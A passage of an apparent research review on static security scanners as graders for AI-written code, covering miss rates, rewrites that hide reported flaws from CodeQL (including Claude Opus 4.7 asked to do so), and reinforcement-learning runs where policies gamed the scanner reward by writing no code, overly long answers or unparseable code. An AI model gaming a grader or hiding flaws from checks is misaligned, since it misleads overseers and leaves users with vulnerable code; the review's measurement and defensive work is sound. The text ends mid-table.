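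Scanners can also fail to analyze all of the code. Semgrep had parsing errors or timeouts on 79% of the snapshots, yet every run ended with a success status. A training loop that treats an empty report as a pass would reward code that the scanner had only partly analyzed.

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) used a stricter definition of detection and got a much lower figure. They counted a vulnerability as detected if the path CodeQL reported passed through the methods involved in the vulnerability. They ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known high-severity vulnerability, and studied the ten rules that raised the most false alarms. Those rules applied to 81 of the vulnerabilities, of which CodeQL found 7 (8.6%).

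CodeQL caught 5 of 52 path injections, in which outside input determines which file a program opens. It caught 2 of 24 cross-site scripting flaws, in which outside input runs as code in a visitor's browser. It missed both SQL injections and all three leaks of sensitive data into logs. Rules with many false alarms may not be typical of CodeQL's rules, and 81 cases is a small sample, but these are common flaws that CodeQL has rules for.

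The same ten rules raised 19,456 false alarms. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed a sample of 500 reported paths and locations, and in 37% of them the program already checked or limited the value in a way CodeQL did not recognize. A grader using such a rule would give code with a correct check the same low score as code with no check.

### Code written by language models

Programs in a training loop are usually much shorter than these projects, which might make them easier to scan. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, mostly or entirely in Python. GPT-4o attempted each of 108 tasks ten times, and criticized and revised its code before submitting it. Each task targeted one common CWE type.

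Human reviewers provided the ground-truth labels. One labeled every program, and a second independently labeled one program from each task. Their agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67, while Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52.

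One program that the scanners passed was supposed to redirect users only to pages on a trusted site. It checked whether the address started with the trusted site's name. But a web address can begin with a user name, so an attacker may be able to put the trusted name there and follow it with the name of another site. Recognizing that the check is too weak requires knowing how browsers read addresses.

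The recall and precision figures also imply that about 32% of the programs CodeQL passes are vulnerable. Among 1,000 programs like these, 390 would be vulnerable. With a recall of 0.34, CodeQL would flag about 133 of the 390. Its precision is 0.67, so those 133 would be about two thirds of the roughly 198 programs it flags. The other 802 programs would pass, and 390 − 133 = 257 of them would be vulnerable.

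In general, if a share v of the programs is vulnerable and the scanner has recall R and precision P, then

vulnerable share of passed programs = v(1 − R) / (1 − vR/P)

A developer who discarded every program that CodeQL flagged would therefore reduce the vulnerable share only from 39% to 32%. If the starting share were 20% instead, and CodeQL flagged the same fractions of vulnerable and secure programs, the share would fall to about 16%.

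These percentages are less exact than you would expect from a sample of 1,080, because ten attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. The reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted, so some programs they labeled secure may have other flaws, and some apparent false alarms may be correct reports of those flaws.

### A set of flaws that almost no tool reported

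In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report the highest miss rate. To compare tools, they gave 50 security-related prompts to five models and analyzed the resulting 250 programs with COBALT, an analyzer from their own company. COBALT searches for suspicious code, describes the possible fault as a formula, and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make the formula true. For 90 programs, Z3 found values that would trigger the fault.

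Six other tools, including Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL, flagged only 2 of these 90 programs between them. Both alerts came from a Semgrep rule about `strcat`, a risky function for joining strings, and were unrelated to the faults that Z3 had proved, so the six tools detected none of those faults.

Most of these faults are integer overflows, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space that holds it. This line of C has the typical form:

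```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The program requests enough memory for n four-byte integers. If sizes are 32-bit numbers, the largest possible size is 2³² − 1, and larger values wrap around, starting again from zero. When n is 2³⁰ + 1, the requested size, 4n, is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program receives four bytes of memory and may then try to write more than a billion integers into it.

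This is hard for a scanner because the same line is safe if the program has already rejected large values of n. A rule that matches the line alone has to flag both versions or neither. A taint tracker may find no source for n in a short function, as with `name` in the lookup example. Even with a known source, the tracker has to work out how large n can be and whether the product fits. Z3 does this arithmetic directly, but ordinary taint tracking does not.

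However, Z3 had no limits on n, so it proved that some value of n causes an overflow, but not that an attacker can supply that value. The assumption of 32-bit sizes is also out of date for most computers. With 64-bit sizes, a positive 32-bit n is too small to make this product overflow. Integer overflow also explains the misses less well for the 22 Python programs than for the 68 C programs, because ordinary Python integers do not wrap around.

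The comparison also favors COBALT because the set includes only programs that COBALT flagged, so it leaves out any flaw that Semgrep caught and COBALT missed. But at least some of COBALT's findings are real. Blain and Noiseux wrote test programs for seven findings that they selected, and six produced a memory error or a successful attack.

They also gave the models their own vulnerable programs to review, and the models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable. A language model can therefore notice at least some flaws that scanners miss. But every program in this test was vulnerable by COBALT's standard, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored perfectly.

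### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Code | Source of truth | What counts as a detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esposito and colleagues | Synthetic Java methods | Known by design | A report with the right CWE type | 38 of 112 types, eight tools together |
| Tang and colleagues | Real C and C++ projects | Public records and fixes | Any report in the selected files | Semgrep 46.5%, CodeQL 2026 release 20.7% |
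| Sajadi and colleagues | Real Java projects | Public records and fixes | A reported path through the vulnerable methods | CodeQL 8.6% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Programs by GPT-4o | Human reviewers | The scanner classifies the program as vulnerable | CodeQL 34%, Semgrep 54% |
| Blain and Noiseux | C and Python programs by five models | COBALT and Z3 | Any report on the program | Six tools together 2% |

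A scanner's detection rate can vary several-fold depending on the denominator, which is the set of flaws a study tests against. The most accurate tool in the comparison by Esposito and colleagues detected 12 of the 112 types in the suite, or 11%. Within those 12 types, it caught 58% of the vulnerable methods, and it raised no false alarms. The 58% would matter to someone choosing a scanner for one of those types, but the 11% is more informative for a grader that judges arbitrary programs, because the policy can write flaws of any type.

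A scanner also needs a rule for the flaw. Hermann and colleagues found that 16 of the 246 analyzers they surveyed check for integer overflow, which fits Blain and Noiseux's near-zero result. A scanner can still miss a flaw it has a rule for. Sajadi and colleagues counted only vulnerabilities that one of the ten CodeQL rules was supposed to cover, and CodeQL missed 74 of 81.

Synthetic code lacks many of the difficulties of real code. Each Juliet method is written to display one flaw, while a real project has its own validation functions, generated files and unusual build settings. Tang and colleagues cite two earlier studies of real vulnerabilities that also found high miss rates. Lipp and colleagues found that C analyzers missed between 47% and 80% of 192 vulnerabilities, and Li and colleagues found that seven Java tools together missed 71%. Programs written by language models are probably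 between the two in difficulty, since they are short but nobody wrote them to illustrate a flaw. No study cited here varied only the kind of code, so it's unclear how much of the difference in miss rates the kind of code explains.

Finally, some studies count a vulnerability as detected only if the alert identifies the right flaw, while others accept any alert. The strict counts are lower, and they are more relevant to training. An alert for the wrong reason still reduces a vulnerable program's reward, but the policy can recover that reward by removing whatever caused the alert. For example, if the scanner flags a program for calling `memset`, the policy can clear memory with a loop instead and get a full security score while the actual vulnerability stays.

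### Which flaws scanners catch, and what a second scanner adds

Scanners do best when a flaw is visible in one recognizable call, or in a short path from an obvious source of outside data to a known dangerous function. In Blain and Noiseux's 250 programs, for instance, the scanners reported `strcat` and the weak random number generator `rand`, among other things. String formatting in a database query, as in the lookup example, also has this form.

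Tool builders have concentrated on a few types of weakness. In the survey by Hermann and colleagues, 52 analyzers check for exposure of sensitive information, 44 for any kind of injection, 40 for reading or writing outside a memory buffer and 32 for SQL injection. Only 12 check for improper access control. The average analyzer covers 2.75 CWE types. These are counts of what the tools aim to find, and only 39 of the 246 papers report recall. The results for path injection in real Java projects show that a commonly targeted weakness can still be hard to detect.

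Coverage also depends on the programming language. Firouzi and Ghafari found that research on secure code generation mostly uses Python, but the survey includes only 6 analyzers for Python, compared with 99 for C and C++ and 86 for Java. The survey covers tools described in academic papers up to 2024, so it is weak evidence of how many commercial scanners support Python.

Running several scanners helps when they detect different types of weakness. On the Juliet suite, the best single tool detected 12 CWE types, the best pair 24 and the best three 30. Six tools reached 38, and the remaining two added none. No type was detectable by more than four of the eight tools, and most were detectable by only one.

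The gain was much smaller on the GPT-4o programs. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable ones and Semgrep flagged 54%. Both flagged the same 30%, so at least one of them flagged 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 0.66 × 0.46, or about 30%, but both missed 42%. Semgrep caught almost everything that CodeQL caught. The next table shows what happens when a developer rejects flagged programs, calculated from the published recall and precision.

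| Reject a program if flagged by | Vulnerable programs rejected | Secure programs rejected | Passed programs still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 32% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 30% |
| Either one | 58% | 37% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 6% | 32% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches another 4% of the vulnerable programs and rejects another 5% of the secure ones, so the share of vulnerable programs among those that pass hardly changes. Rejecting only the programs that both scanners flag greatly reduces false alarms but misses 70% of the vulnerable programs. Neither approach brings the vulnerable share of passing programs much below 30%.

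None of the code in these five studies was written to evade a scanner. The miss rates are averages over the flaws that happened to be in each sample, whereas an attacker can choose which flaw to plant. About 42% of the vulnerable GPT-4o programs pass both scanners as they are, so an attacker could use code like that without disguising it. The figures don't show how many of the other 58% would pass after a rewrite that leaves the flaw in place.

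## Tests that rewrite known bugs and see whether scanners still report them

Software engineers can test a scanner by taking a program in which it reports a bug, rewriting the code without changing its behavior, and running the scanner again. The bug is still there, so if the scanner no longer reports it, there is a gap in what it can detect.

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a false negative in PMD, an analyzer for Java. One PMD rule flags constants that a programmer should share among all objects of a class. It flagged a constant set to `42` but not one set to `(42)`, because the parentheses changed the shape of the syntax tree.

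These tests are a form of metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two outputs instead of comparing each output with a right answer. The tester therefore doesn't need a complete list of the program's flaws, but has to check that the rewrite didn't remove the reported flaw. If it did, the scanner is right to report nothing.

The researchers who run these tests want to fix the scanners, and they usually report what they find to the scanners' developers. A poisoner can rewrite code in the same way, but would keep any gap in a scanner's detection secret and use it.

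### Three ways to run the test

The simplest version applies a fixed set of small edits. Cui and colleagues tested PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, three Java analyzers that look for many kinds of defect, including some security flaws. They started from 5,553 programs that the tools' developers had written to test their own rules. A script made changes that preserved each program's behavior, such as replacing `false` with `false || false`, and compared the reports before and after. The runs took about four and a half hours in total and exposed 12 misses and 2 false alarms. Thirteen of these 14 faults were in PMD, one was in SpotBugs and none were in SonarQube. Most of the affected rules concern code quality, not security.

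*STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 700 rules from five Java analyzers, using language models for most of the work. For each rule, a model reads the description, writes a short program containing the bug, and writes a test that triggers it. The model then writes three variants of the program for each of up to nine kinds of rewrite. StaAgent keeps a variant only if it compiles and behaves like the original on the tests.

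StaAgent found 64 faults. In 43 of them, the analyzer reported the bug in the original program but missed it in a rewritten variant. In the other 21, it missed the bug in the original too, so the rule failed on a plain example of what it was supposed to find. The system also produced many false leads: across five language models it raised 330 candidate faults, of which the researchers confirmed 85 by hand, or 64 after removing duplicates. One of the models, DeepSeek-Coder, sometimes repaired the bug while rewriting the program, so the analyzer was right not to report it.

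µSE, a framework for testing Android security tools, plants new flaws instead of rewriting reported ones. Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, used it on tools that look for leaks of private data. µSE inserts a few lines that read some information and write it to the device's log, and it does this at thousands of places in an app. It then runs the app automatically and discards every leak that it does not see happen. Of 54,936 leaks planted in 15 apps, 8,250 passed this filter.

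In an earlier round with seven of the apps, FlowDroid, a widely used leak detector, missed 987 of 2,026 working leaks, or 49%. Ami and colleagues traced these misses to 13 separate faults. They later found nine more in a tool called Argus and three in HornDroid, which has a formal proof of soundness. HornDroid crashed or ran out of time on 27 of 31 modified apps, and it missed 32 of the 46 leaks in the other four. Despite the proof, some of the missed leaks were in basic functions that run whenever an app opens a screen.

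### Why analyzers miss equivalent code

Cui and colleagues also studied 350 older faults that the developers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube had already fixed. The most common cause, at 36%, was a rule that did not cover some form the code could take or some exception. Another 29% came from language features or libraries that the tool did not handle, often because they were newer than the rule. Errors in type resolution, which works out what kind of value an expression holds, caused 11%. Since 270 of the faults were false alarms and 80 were misses, the shares for misses alone could differ.

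The Android tools had similar problems. Eleven of the 25 faults involved callbacks, functions that Android runs in response to events such as a tap on the screen. FlowDroid works from a list of callbacks and can miss code in any callback not on the list. Another FlowDroid fault involved fragments, a standard building block for app screens. More than 90% of the leading apps the study surveyed used fragments, so a developer could easily have hidden a leak from FlowDroid by accident.

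Many tools had the same faults. Ami and colleagues tested seven leak detectors and found each of the 25 faults in at least two of them. Two tools built on FlowDroid's code had all 13 of its faults. HornDroid had all nine of Argus's faults, although its developers built it independently. This is further evidence against multiplying miss rates as if scanners failed independently. A different design sometimes helps, though. BlueSeal, another leak detector, completed its analysis for 12 of the FlowDroid faults and four of the Argus faults. It had only one of those 12 FlowDroid faults, but all four of the Argus faults.

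### How fast developers close the gaps

The developers' responses give some idea of how quickly defenders can fix a scanner once they know about a gap. *Finding and Understanding Defects in Static Analyzers by Constructing Automated Oracles* (2024) adds a comparison from outside Java and Android, covering the analyzers that come with the Clang and GCC compilers and a third tool, Pinpoint.

| Study | Faults found | Developers' response |
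|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 14 | 9 fixed, 2 more confirmed, 3 awaiting a reply |
| Nnorom and colleagues | 64 | 2 fixed, 3 more confirmed, 59 awaiting a reply |
| *Finding and Understanding Defects in Static Analyzers* | 38 | 28 confirmed or fixed |
| Ami and colleagues | 25 | 1 patched, but present again in later versions |

The low figure for StaAgent may partly reflect when the researchers counted, since most of their reports had no answer yet.

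None of these studies measured repair times systematically, but Cui and colleagues describe some slow cases. PMD's developers took more than a year to resolve a group of confirmed faults in type resolution, because they had to improve the whole module. SonarQube's developers confirmed one miss but had no immediate plan to fix it, because it would take too much work. They said they had designed the engine to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs.

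Users push developers in the same direction. Of the 103 repaired SonarQube faults in the historical set, 100 were false alarms. Cui and colleagues note that users are more likely to report a false alarm than a miss, which is unsurprising because a miss produces no warning for them to see. Anyone who uses such a tool as a grader inherits this preference for fixing false alarms over misses.

SpotBugs's developers also declined to confirm some reports because people seemed unlikely to write the programs involved. That is reasonable for a tool that reviews human code, but less so for one that grades AI-written code.

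Repairs to a scanner don't always last. FlowDroid's developers accepted a patch for the fragment fault in December 2017, but later versions missed the same leaks again. Version 2.7.1 also missed two kinds of leak that versions 2.5.1 and 2.6.1 had caught. A defender who relies on a repair therefore has to keep the test that exposed the fault and rerun it on every new release.

An analyzer can also still have many faults after its developers fix the known ones. Nnorom and colleagues reran Statfier, an earlier testing tool, on current versions of the analyzers. Statfier found no faults in SonarQube, probably because the developers had fixed the ones it found originally, but StaAgent found 18 in the same version.

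The overlap between the two testing tools gives a rough idea of how many faults remain. In SpotBugs, StaAgent found 28 faults and Statfier found 12, including 8 that StaAgent also found. If StaAgent found the same share, two thirds, of all the faults that such tests can reach, the total would be about 28 ÷ (2/3) = 42, and both tools would have missed about 10 of them. This assumes every fault is equally easy to find, which is doubtful. When both tools started from the same set of programs, they found 10 and 12 faults in SpotBugs with none in common, which would suggest a much larger total.

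### How often a rewrite gets through

Automatic tests that take little effort can clearly find bugs that a scanner misses even though they are close to its existing rules. But the number of faults found does not give the probability that a new rewrite will evade the scanner, because each fault counts once however many variants expose it, and nobody chose the rewrites to resemble what a policy or an attacker would write. FlowDroid's 49% is a miss rate, but only for leaks that µSE inserted in places chosen because they are hard to analyze.

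Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, measured how often vulnerable code could be rewritten so that CodeQL no longer reported the flaw. They used 172 vulnerable data flows that CodeQL reports in real JavaScript packages. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 each report and the code involved, but not CodeQL's rules. They asked it to rewrite one function so that the flaw remained, the change looked like routine maintenance and the report disappeared. The model made three separate attempts at each flow, with no feedback from earlier ones. One researcher checked all 514 valid attempts by hand, and another rechecked every success. The two confirmed that the dangerous data still reached its destination, but did not build exploits.

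The report disappeared in 70 attempts, or 13.6%. At least one of the three attempts succeeded for 26.2% of the flows, at a cost of about $0.51 per successful flow. If attempts were independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts would predict 1 − (1 − 0.136)³, or about 35%. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that some flows are much easier to hide than others, so extra attempts help less than the formula predicts. But the share of flows hidden was still rising at the third attempt, and a model that could read CodeQL's rules would probably do better.

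The researchers also asked the same model to make the same functions more readable, without mentioning the report. None of these 516 rewrites removed the report, although they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the targeted rewrites. Ordinary variation in style therefore seems very unlikely to hide a flow that CodeQL already reports. The danger comes from edits that someone makes or selects because they remove the report. Cao and colleagues point out that GitHub judges its automatic repair tool, Copilot Autofix, by whether the alert disappears, no new alert appears and the tests still pass. A training reward that combines functional tests with a scanner relies on much the same evidence.

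All 70 successful rewrites used one of seven gaps in CodeQL, and 64 of them involved library functions that CodeQL already partly covers. A single function accounted for 43 of the 70 (61%), so fixing that gap would have stopped those rewrites, at least until the model tried something else. All 70 also worked against a newer release of CodeQL. The paper does not mention reporting the gaps to GitHub, so this is not evidence that GitHub is slow to fix them.

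Many of the rewrites also evaded tools that the model had not targeted. ODGen, a separately built data-flow analyzer, missed 32 (74%) of the 43 successful rewrites of flows it had originally detected, compared with 24% of the rewrites that CodeQL still caught. Nearly all of the 32 used the same kind of rewrite. The researchers could compare CodeQL, ODGen and njsscan, a pattern-matching scanner, on 30 successful rewrites whose original flaws all three had detected. Sixteen of the 30 evaded all three. Most of these comparisons involved path injection, so the overlap could differ for other flaws.

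## Training runs that reward code for passing a scanner

Claude Opus 4.7 hid flaws from CodeQL because researchers asked it to. A model trained to pass a scanner gets no such request, but training reinforces any change that removes a report. If fixing the flaw is the easiest way to do that, the scanner can be a useful grader even though it misses many flaws. If another way is easier, the model will tend to learn that instead. Several research groups have trained models this way and seen both outcomes.

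### Why a scanner is an attractive grader

One scanner can grade any number of tasks, but a security test that runs the code needs an attack input and a way to tell whether the attack worked, and someone has to write both for each task. CWEval, a benchmark that uses such tests, has 119 tasks. Liu and colleagues had 78,000 security prompts for reinforcement learning and graded the resulting code with one scanner, Amazon's CodeGuru, which has 131 documented checks for Python.

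A scanner can also grade code without a reference solution. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists rewards from static analysis as a standard type. Its examples are syntax errors, type mismatches and style violations, which are easier to recognize than security flaws.

If its version and rules stay the same, a scanner should also give the same report on the same program every time, so a developer can trace a penalty to a particular rule and line. A language model used as a judge may give different results for the same code.

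Scanner reports can also help before reinforcement learning begins. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues had language models use CodeGuru's reports to repair vulnerable programs. The researchers kept only the repairs that CodeGuru cleared, which gave them 32,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs for fine-tuning. About a quarter of the repairs failed on the first attempt, even though the models had been told where each flaw was and how to fix it.

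None of this requires a perfect scanner. As the earlier calculation showed, a policy may replace most plain flaws with secure code even if the scanner misses the disguised ones.

### Combining a detector with functional tests

Yao and colleagues' method, REAL, uses a reward that gives equal weight to the share of functional tests passed and a pass-or-fail result from their own source-to-sink detector. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of security tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks, and covers 17 types of weakness. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all database lookups prone to SQL injection.

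They also trained versions with only half of the reward, and fine-tuned a model on safe reference solutions for comparison. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "Clean" means the detector reported nothing.

| Training | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Functional tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
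| Detector only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and detector (REAL) | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on safe solutions | 87% | 51% | 46% | 81% | 89% | 73% |

The strongest argument for adding a vulnerability detector as a second grader is the SafeSQL result for training on functional tests alone. The detector cleared 88% of the model's programs before this training and 5 of 85 (about 6%) afterward. The two smaller models also fell, from about 50% to below 10%. Yao and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the functional tests gave no extra reward for using parameterized queries.

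With the detector in the reward, the policy produced clean code with almost no loss of function. In one example, early in training, the smallest model pasted user input into the query and used AND where the task called for OR. It then switched to a parameterized query while the logic was still wrong, and finally corrected the logic and converted the inputs to numbers. SQL injection is a favorable case for this kind of training because parameterizing the query is both the real fix and an easy way to satisfy the detector.

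The final evaluation is much less informative than it looks, because its "clean" columns come from the same detector that supplied the reward. A flaw that the detector missed in training would also count as a success in the final score. Even the perfect score on SafeSQL could come from a policy that sometimes writes insecure queries that the detector passes.

The detector cleared only 51% of the fine-tuned model's programs on SecCodePLT+, even though the model had learned from solutions that were supposed to be safe. The model may have failed to learn safe habits, or the detector may have flagged some secure programs, since Yao and colleagues deliberately made it quick to flag code. If it did, part of REAL's lead would come from learning what the detector accepts.

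The same problem affects a comparison of two sources for the security reward, the detector and executed safety tests. On SecCodePLT+, 62% of programs from the detector-trained model both worked and passed the detector, against 32% for the model trained on safety tests, but only the first model had been trained with the detector used for scoring. The functional results, a fairer comparison, also favored the detector, by 76% to 63% on SecCodePLT+ and by 86% to 85% on SafeSQL. However, when Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) retested REAL's reward with held-out security tests in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, it produced code that was both functional and secure 57% of the time, compared with 69% for a reward based on executed attacks.

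### Training on tens of thousands of security prompts

Liu and colleagues worked on a larger scale. To build PurpCode, they gathered about 92,000 pieces of suspect code and kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru confirmed a flaw. A language model then turned these into prompts likely to produce similar flaws. The prompts covered 90 CWE types, but only types an existing scanner could recognize.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, called rule learning, the model imitated answers that listed the relevant security rules before giving code. The researchers kept only answers that passed their automatic checks. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, using CodeGuru's findings of medium or higher severity as the security check. They used functional tests to grade answers to a separate set of 46,000 ordinary coding tasks. The main model started from Qwen2.5-32B,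 and a 14-billion-parameter version was used for controlled comparisons.

To avoid starting CodeGuru separately for each response, Liu and colleagues packed many programs into a single request, as if they were files in one repository. They balanced the batches by total lines of code so that none would take much longer than the rest. The software also sent the functional tests and the requests to model judges before the scan began, and collected those results afterward.

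### The reward for writing nothing

In both REAL and PurpCode, the policy learned to earn a full security score by writing no code. Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving full marks only when a response contains code and CodeGuru clears it. A refusal without code earns 0.8, and vulnerable code earns 0. Refusals earn some credit because some of the training prompts ask for code that nobody should write, and because they considered a refusal better than a vulnerable program.

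A reward of 0.8 for refusing still leaves some incentive to refuse. If the policy has a probability p of writing code that CodeGuru clears, its expected reward for trying is p, so refusing yields more whenever p is below 0.8. GRPO has the same threshold. In a group of eight responses with four clean programs, three flagged ones and one refusal, the mean reward is (4 + 0.8)/8 = 0.6, so the refusal has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Once the mean rises above 0.8, the advantage of a refusal turns negative.

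The policy apparently did not settle into refusing before it reached that point, though it could have. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 97% of a set of harmless coding requests with code that CodeGuru cleared, up from 84%. Other parts of the training probably helped, since they included 11,000 basic security questions on which the model lost reward for refusing.

The repair also doesn't require the code to do anything useful. A function that always returns the same value would meet both conditions on a security prompt. The model's scores on ordinary coding benchmarks changed by only two or three points, so it did not generally start writing trivial programs. Functional tests on the security prompts would catch such code more directly, but someone would have to write them, which gives up part of the scanner's advantage.

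Naik and colleagues, a separate team in the same Amazon competition as Liu and colleagues, added their own protection against empty answers. Their reward for a harmless response was

r = m × (a/5) × min(1, 800/x) − v

where a is a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, x is the length of the answer in tokens (short pieces of text), and v is 1 if CodeGuru flags the code and 0 otherwise. The factor m is 1 if the response contains code exactly when a reference response does, and 0.5 if not. A fully helpful answer with clean code therefore earns 1, and the same answer with flagged code earns 0. An answer that leaves out expected code earns at most 0.5.

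The term with 800 reduces the reward for answers of more than 800 tokens. Naik and colleagues added it because the policy had found a different exploit and begun to write much longer answers, which tended to set off fewer flags. They don't explain why length helped. This exploit shows that a policy can reduce the number of flags by changing features of its answers that have no obvious connection to security.

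They also ran short of useful feedback. Their starting model already did well on most prompts, and for nearly 90% of prompts, every response in the group received the same reward, so those prompts contributed nothing to the update. After they rebalanced the data, the share was still 87.5%. Once a policy has learned to satisfy the scanner, it gets little further guidance from it, whether or not its code is secure.

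Code that does not parse can count as clean, just as no code can. *SecureCodeRL* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems and subtracted reward for Bandit findings. Its pilot compared four versions of the model on 20 prompts each. Between 40% and 85% of the programs had syntax errors, depending on the version, yet all counted as clean. Bandit builds a syntax tree before it applies its rules, so it could not have checked the broken programs properly. With a weight of 0.4 on security, a program that cannot start still earns 0.4. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* avoids this by running its static check only on code that parses, and REAL's penalty for programs that don't run has a similar effect.

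*SecureCodeRL* shows a similar pattern in a larger comparison of untrained models. StarCoder2-7B produced valid syntax 20% of the time and had the highest clean rate, 99.7%, while DeepSeek-6.7B produced valid syntax 83% of the time and had the lowest, 96.3%. The programs for these problems also read some numbers and print an answer, which leaves few openings for the flaws Bandit looks for.

The pilot provides no evidence about whether penalizing Bandit's findings makes code safer, because Bandit was both the training scanner and the final security check, and it reported no findings. The best version wrote valid programs more often than the fine-tuned starting model (60% against 45%), but *SecureCodeRL* attributes this to partial credit for programs that parse, run and print something.

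*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. It lists this exploit, in which models write trivial code, among the results of optimizing a single automatic signal.

### Three kinds of final check

PurpCode is the most informative of these systems because Liu and colleagues evaluated it with the scanner used in training, another scanner, and tests that run the code. The table gives the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses that were secure. For CWEval, a response counts only if the program also works.

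| Evaluation | Security check | Before training | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Red-team conversations | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Executed tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score that came from a scanner alone, but the score on CWEval, which executes tests, rose only from 48% to 52%. This fits a model that learned to satisfy scanners without writing more secure code, but the evidence is weak. All the published CWEval scores for this comparison are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks with one answer each. The rise would then amount to one more task passed, and a test that small could easily miss a real improvement of ten points.

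The CodeLMSec result is better evidence than the CodeGuru results because CodeQL did not supply the reward. The policy evidently learned more than CodeGuru's particular rules. Still, Liu and colleagues used CodeQL to help label the code their training prompts were based on. The two scanners may also miss many of the same flaws.

A scanner-based evaluation can reward missing code, just as training did. SafeCoder, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues applied to the same starting model, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec. On CWEval, which also requires the code to work, it scored 20%, compared with 48% for the starting model. Liu and colleagues conclude that its apparent security came largely from refusing requests. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. ProSec, another earlier method, scored only 52.1% on CodeLMSec but had the highest CWEval score, at 56%.

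The red-team conversations have a similar limitation, although they came from real opponents. Five university teams tried to make an earlier PurpCode model misbehave, and CodeGuru's results determined whether the code counted as insecure. A team that got the model to write a flaw CodeGuru misses would have gained nothing. The competition therefore tested resistance to attackers who wanted the scanner to report a flaw, unlike a poisoner, who wants to avoid detection.

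### Replacing the scanner with a learned model

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, argue that scanners are poorly suited to rewarding code during training because they cover too few types of weakness, tools such as CodeQL are too slow for thousands of programs per training step, and many tools need code that compiles, while coding tasks often ask for a single function. Liu and colleagues, however, scanned thousands of programs in under a minute. They used CodeGuru on Python, which needs no compilation, so scanning speed depends on the tool and the language.

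SecCoderX, a method by Wu and colleagues, replaces the scanner with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They first trained this grader on 37,000 labeled code samples with written explanations of why each was or wasn't vulnerable, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. When the grader is used to train a code-writing model, it also receives the type of weakness each prompt was designed to provoke, so it only has to check for that one. Across four benchmarks, it missed an average of about a fifth of vulnerable programs (81% recall), and about four in ten of its alarms were false (59% precision).

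The reward has no functional tests. Wu and colleagues considered them too expensive to write for 24,000 varied prompts, so they compare each program with one that the untrained model wrote for the same prompt. The complete formula is

r = f + u + l + u × l × (1 + q)

Here f is 1 for correct formatting, and u is 2 if the learned model classifies the code as secure and 0 if not. The length term l is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the comparison program, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The term q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are. The next table shows four worked cases, with q = 0 for the empty program and 0.5 for the others.

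| Program | u | l | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, similar length | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Judged vulnerable, similar length | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty, judged secure | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Judged secure, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | −5 |

An empty program now scores well below a vulnerable one, so a model no longer benefits from writing no code. But a secure program that is 60% longer than the original scores even lower. Some fixes need that much code, for instance when a ten-line function has no input checks. The formula also doesn't measure whether a program works. Reversing a comparison could break the program without changing its length, and would barely change the tree.

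Removing one term at a time shows what each contributes. Without the vulnerability verdict, the share of secure programs fell by 6 percentage points, and without the length term it fell by almost as much. Removing the tree comparison lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but raised security by 2 and slightly raised the combined score. The length term therefore has clearer support than the tree comparison.

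For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues used CyberSecEval's own checker, which Liu and colleagues describe as pattern matching, and CWEval's tests, which execute the code. They did not use their learned model. Because CyberSecEval has no functional tests, a language model judged whether the programs written for that benchmark did what the prompt asked. The combined score below is the average functional score, with every insecure program counted as zero.

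| Model | CyberSecEval, combined score | CWEval, combined score | CWEval, secure programs |
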